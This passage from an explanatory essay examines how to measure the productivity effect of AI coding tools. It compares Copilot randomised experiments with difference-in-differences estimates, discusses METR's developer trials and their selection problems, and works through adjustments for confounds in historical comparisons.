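To estimate the effect on people who actually used Copilot, Cui and colleagues in essence divide the difference in output between the two groups by the difference in how many used it. Over the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, the offer of Copilot raised completed pull requests by about 4 per cent, and the effect on users comes out at 22 per cent, which implies that the offer had raised average use by only about 18 percentage points. Dividing by 0.18 enlarges the random error as much as the effect, so the estimate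 of 22 per cent has a standard error of 22. (The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance, and the true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.)

The main estimate combines all three companies and gives more weight to the weeks when the groups differed most. It shows that developers who used Copilot completed 26 per cent more pull requests, with a standard error of 10.3, so the gain could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 46 per cent. Without the weights, the estimate falls to 19 per cent and the standard error rises to 15. Cui and colleagues also left out an earlier experiment at Accenture, which the company had abandoned after laying off 42 per cent of the participating developers. The estimate from that experiment was 39 per cent fewer pull requests, with a standard error of 37, and including it would reduce the combined gain to 21 per cent.

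The study is especially useful here because it also estimates the effect without relying on chance. With difference-in-differences, it compares each developer's change on starting to use Copilot with the change among colleagues who had not started. These are the results for pull requests, in per cent, with standard errors in brackets:

| Estimate | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer | Combined |
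|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 7.6 (2.5) | 52.7 (9.5) | 1.7 (2.5) | 6.2 (1.7) |
| Experiment | 27.4 (12.9) | 17.9 (18.7) | 54.0 (42.6) | 26.1 (10.3) |
| Gap between them | 20 | −35 | 52 | 20 |
| Gap in standard errors | 1.5 | −1.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

The last row treats the two estimates as independent, which is only roughly true because they use the same developers. A gap usually has to reach about two standard errors before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. None of these gaps is that large, although the combined one comes close.

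The same pattern appears when Cui and colleagues separate developers' first three months with Copilot from the time after. Difference-in-differences gives gains of 2 per cent at first and 11 per cent later, which looks like people learning to use the tool. The experimental estimates are 32 per cent in both periods, with standard errors of 18 and 22 points. They are higher by 30 and 21 points, or 1.6 and 0.9 standard errors. Noise could account for both gaps, so the experiment can't show whether developers were learning.

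If the gap is real, it could come from bias or from the two methods measuring effects on different groups of developers. The experiment measures the effect on developers who took up Copilot because the company offered or encouraged it, such as juniors who read every email. Difference-in-differences covers everyone who adopted it. At Accenture the difference-in-differences estimate also depends heavily on the statistical model. Developers there completed only about 0.13 pull requests a week, and a model better suited to such small counts cuts the estimate from 53 per cent to 23.

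Doctors learned to expect weaker designs to overstate the benefits of a new treatment, but in this study the weaker design, difference-in-differences, gave the lower combined estimate. That design uses colleagues from the same months rather than an earlier period, so the result does not show that historical baselines understate the gain. It does suggest that nobody can correct a software estimate by assuming that the bias runs in the same direction as in medicine. The later study of GitHub users by Demirer and colleagues, which shares two authors with this one, found without randomisation that autocomplete increased pull requests by 11 per cent, well inside the experiment's range.

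### Developers who would not work without AI

In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Each developer did both kinds of task in the same months, and chose the tasks without knowing which would allow AI. Differences in people, tasks and period therefore cancel out on average, which no comparison with 2021 can achieve. The trial measured how long tasks took to finish, so extra lines of code did not count as output.

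Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), but the developers thought afterwards that AI had made them 20 per cent faster. The result covers a small group of experts working on mature projects with tools that were out of date by the end of 2026. The gap between what they believed and what was measured remains more useful, because it is a reason to distrust any ratio built on people's guesses about how long work would have taken by hand.

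The second trial, the one that METR judged unreliable in February 2026, had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. The table turns the results of both trials into output ratios, with the Copilot experiments for comparison:

| Randomised trial | Output ratio | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot at three companies, 2022–2023 | 1.26 | 1.06 to 1.46 |
| METR, early 2025 | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
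| METR, from August 2025, 10 returning developers | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| METR, from August 2025, 47 new developers | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

METR thinks its estimates for late 2025 are probably too low, because some developers did not submit the tasks where they expected AI to help most. In an invented example, a developer has six routine tasks that take 5 hours each by hand, and AI saves 10 per cent on them. Four other tasks take 10 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. All ten tasks take 70 hours by hand and 35 with AI, a ratio of 2. If the developer submits only the routine ones, the trial measures 30 hours against 27, a ratio of 1.1. METR believes the problem affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error, but those developers may be the ones who gain most from the tools.

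Other measurements also became less reliable. Developers running several agents at once could not say how long each task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. Some also said that the finished work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote, so the trial was no longer comparing times for quite the same work.

METR is considering several other designs. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade more people to give up AI for a while. Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing which tasks to include. Assigning people rather than tasks to work without AI would also prevent this, but even more people might refuse to join, and the results would be less precise. METR also plans to study existing records, such as GitHub commits and transcripts of coding sessions.

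Comparing current work with records from 2021 avoids METR's problem of missing tasks, but the comparison is also confounded by everything else that has changed since then. As the tools improve, more developers will refuse to take part in trials, and the comparison with 2021 will become more confounded as more time passes.

The ratios from company and student records, between about 2 and 8, are far above any in the table. Bias need not explain the whole difference, because most of the records reach into 2026, when agents were much stronger, while the trials end with the tools of late 2025 or early 2026. The customer-support company is a fairer test. Its output per engineer doubled, but He and colleagues attributed a factor of about 1.46 to AI when they compared output within the same months, which is close to the trial results.

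### A small control group in the present

Pocock's original idea of combining old and new controls suits a firm in this position. Suppose its engineers produced 10 units a month in 2021 and produce 32 now, for a ratio of 3.2. The firm asks a random selection of them to work without AI for two weeks, for extra pay, and finds that they produce at a rate of 14 units a month. The 2021 rate was therefore too low as a baseline by a factor of 1.4, and the AI effect is 32 / 14, or 2.3. If the 14 could be off by 3 either way, the effect is between 1.9 and 2.9. That is still a wide range, but the firm no longer has to guess at the effects of changes in staff, tasks and ordinary tools, because the 14 already includes them.

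If the present group had produced 10 units, in line with the old records, the firm could pool the two and get a more precise baseline. Hatswell and colleagues mention this approach, which statisticians call "test then pool". But a very small group will often seem to match the old records because the test can't detect a difference.

Two weeks without AI may also understate how productive people would be if they had never had it. One developer told METR that working the old way was like crossing the city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. People who are out of practice work more slowly, so using them as the baseline would overstate the gain from AI. A firm could run a longer trial and exclude the first week's data, though fewer engineers would agree to take part.

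### How much confounding a ratio can survive

Most readers of a published ratio can't run such a trial, but they can calculate what the ratio would become under reasonable guesses about the confounds. The table does this for two ratios of lines of code, using illustrative values. The factor of 1.1 for people represents a slightly stronger group, and the 1.5 for tasks and templates is a little less than the change between the student classes of 2021 and 2022. The 1.8 for verbosity is Kwa's estimate from METR's first trial, rounded.

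| | Student projects, 2025 against 2021–2023 | Anthropic engineers, spring 2026 against 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed ratio | 3.2 | 8 |
| After dividing by 1.1 for people | 2.9 | 7.3 |
| After dividing by 1.5 for tasks and templates | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| After dividing by 1.8 for verbosity | 1.1 | 2.7 |

The three confounds multiply to 2.97. Dividing by that brings the student ratio close to 1, but Anthropic's engineers would still be producing 2.7 times as much comparable code. That figure covers only code, and by Kwa's square-root formula the uplift for the whole job would be about 1.6 times.

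Suppose the guessed factor for people could be wrong by 1.2 times either way, the one for tasks by 1.4 and the one for verbosity by 1.5. If all three errors ran in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of 2.5. Independent errors partly cancel, and combining their logarithms as the square root of the sum of squares gives a factor of about 1.75. The student ratio then lies between 0.6 and 1.9, and Anthropic's between 1.5 and 4.7. On these assumptions, only the student data are compatible with no effect.

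Working backwards from the observed ratio avoids having to guess the size of each confound. Confounds can explain the whole ratio only if they multiply to it. For a ratio of 3.2, three factors of about 1.5 would be enough, and the student course may well have had them. A ratio of 8 would take three factors of 2, so the engineers would have to be twice as good, have tasks twice as easy and write twice as many lines for the same function. A ratio of 10 would take three factors of 2.15, which helps explain why Glasziou and colleagues chose a threshold around there.

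The calculation can mislead if its factors overlap or if it divides by a useful change that the tools caused. If a new template adds 1,000 lines to every project, counting them under both templates and verbosity removes them twice. If students chose more ambitious projects because they had AI, dividing by 1.5 for tasks removes part of the gain. Verbosity caused by the tools can still be divided out because it adds nothing useful.

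The factor for people can also be below 1, if the new group is less experienced, so anyone who divides only by numbers above 1 is assuming in advance that the gain is smaller than it looks. With a factor of 0.8 instead of 1.1, the student ratio would be 1.5 and Anthropic's would be 3.7.

### What a report has to state

Leaving out one piece of information can undermine a careful comparison. Hatswell and colleagues tested their ten questions on a study of cetuximab, a drug for bowel cancer. To estimate the drug's benefit over standard care, the study's researchers had traced 66 earlier patients at three of the main trial's hospitals. Hatswell and colleagues thought this a sensible attempt, but the researchers did not publish the patients' characteristics, so nobody could check how closely they resembled the people in the trial.

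To let a reader make the calculation in the table, a report on AI-assisted output has to state:

- what it counts as output, what the count leaves out, and whether the rules were the same in both periods
- what it divides by (employees, contributors or hours), and over what length of time
- the base period, when the analyst chose it, and the ratio for other reasonable bases
- how many people or projects each period includes, and how widely their results vary
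- how experienced the people were in each period, how many of them worked in both, and which AI tools they had
- the mix of work and the size of teams in each period
- the dates of other changes, such as new targets, templates or testing systems
- an estimate of verbosity from the organisation's own code, or a second measure from nearer the user, such as releases

Firms already have most of these in their records. If the report leaves one out, the reader has to use a wide range for that factor instead of a single number. For example, if only the range for tasks is missing and the true factor could be anywhere from 1 to 2, the other two values in the table put Anthropic's ratio between 2.0 and 4.0.
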